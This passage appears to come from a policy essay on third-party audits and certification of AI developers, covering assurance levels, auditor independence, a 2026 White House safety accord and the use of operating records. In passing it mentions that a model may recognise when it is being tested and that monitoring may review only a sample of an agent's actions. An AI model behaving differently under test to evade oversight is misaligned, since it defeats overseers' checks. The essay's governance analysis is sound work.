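A clean result from an outside review is reassuring only if the review would probably have found a problem if there were one. Suppose a grantor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the review never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the review detects 90% of dangerous models, but only to 11% if it detects half of them.

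Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Even when developers share private information, they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much an auditor can see. At level 1, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can judge little beyond a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

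The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. Anyone who grants a privilege based on an audit today must therefore accept that a determined developer might have fooled the auditor. A website can probably tolerate that risk, because it can block an agent as soon as something goes wrong. But the risk makes an audit a poor basis for immunity from lawsuits, because the immunity would cover injuries that happened before anyone discovered the deception.

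The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. That is a good reason for auditors to interview those teams and read their records, but it does not justify letting the company choose the auditor.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

In Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful when factories no longer chose or paid them. AI evaluators mostly work under something closer to the old system. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small organisations that could come to depend on money from the companies they assess.

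An evaluator that takes no fee can still have a reason to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions overlook recent employment at an AI company, past consulting work and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose that a developer's competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator.

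Of Bak-Coleman's objections, the one about future access is the hardest to answer with a disclosure rule. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine private models, so it may worry that a harsh report will end its access, even if the developer makes no threat. A grantor could remove this worry by making the evaluator's continued access a condition of the privilege.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standardising contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and creating a non-profit to oversee the auditors. Their co-authors include people from METR, Fathom and AIUC, which have an interest in how outside checks develop.

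The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and fees from participating developers would fund the system. Developers would then have less influence over who audited them. The Gujarat trial also paid for independent rechecks, and a clearinghouse would need something similar to find out whether its auditors were accurate.

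The fees would be voluntary, which could be a serious weakness because the developers with most to hide could stay out. A government could give them a reason to join by granting safety privileges only to developers that accept an assigned auditor.

A federal body could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it would leave the audits to private firms under government oversight. An official who assigned the auditors could still send a friendly one to a favoured company. Choosing at random among qualified auditors would make that much harder.

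The rules must also cover the right products. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Because the law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke it.

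### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced AI. As worded in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord calls for four layers at each company: internal controls over its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

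The outside auditor assesses only whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a developer designs its monitoring to review one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions, the auditor could confirm that it does so without considering whether one in 1,000 is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO would also judge whether the precautions were adequate.

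Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator that helped design a company's controls might therefore count as independent, and two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound.

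Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord imposes no new legal requirements. A good audit does not earn the developer any permission or legal protection, so the accord is not a safety privilege, though a grantor could build one on it by asking applicants for their full audit reports. The extra cost would be small because the companies have already promised to have the audits done. The grantor would have to reject any report in which the auditor did not state what they had left out.

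### Operating records and company practice

Supporters of certification can reply that a certificate need not rest mainly on tests of a model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would certify a product's effects in real use over time. Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The certifier wants to know how a model behaves in real work, so with a record of that work, it matters much less whether the model can recognise a test. The record also covers the safeguards, staff and customers around the model, which most tests leave out.

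A system's track record is most informative about common, visible mistakes. It is much less informative about rare disasters, and a new model has no track record.

Operating records also depend on someone reporting the failures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory system for reporting AI failures like the one for aircraft accidents. They also say companies are penalized for honesty, because documenting a product's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and potential litigants material to use against them. If the certificate depended on a low number of reported failures, the temptation to keep quiet would be even stronger, as some workers described at OSHA's member sites. A certifier could count unreported failures much more heavily than reported ones, and look for them in customers' complaints and a random sample of logs.

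A company's practices can change as quickly as its models. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team. A certificate that relied on such a team's work should lapse when the team is disbanded, even if the product has not changed.

A developer's past releases can nevertheless help a certifier decide how far to trust tests of the next one. Before each release, the developer could predict how often its product would make particular mistakes in real use, and an outside auditor could later compare the predictions with the logs. If the developer had predicted errors in 1% of cases for its last three products and the auditor had found about 1% each time, its tests of a fourth would deserve some weight. If the auditor had found 5%, the certifier could require a longer period of close supervision, even if the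 new test results were good.
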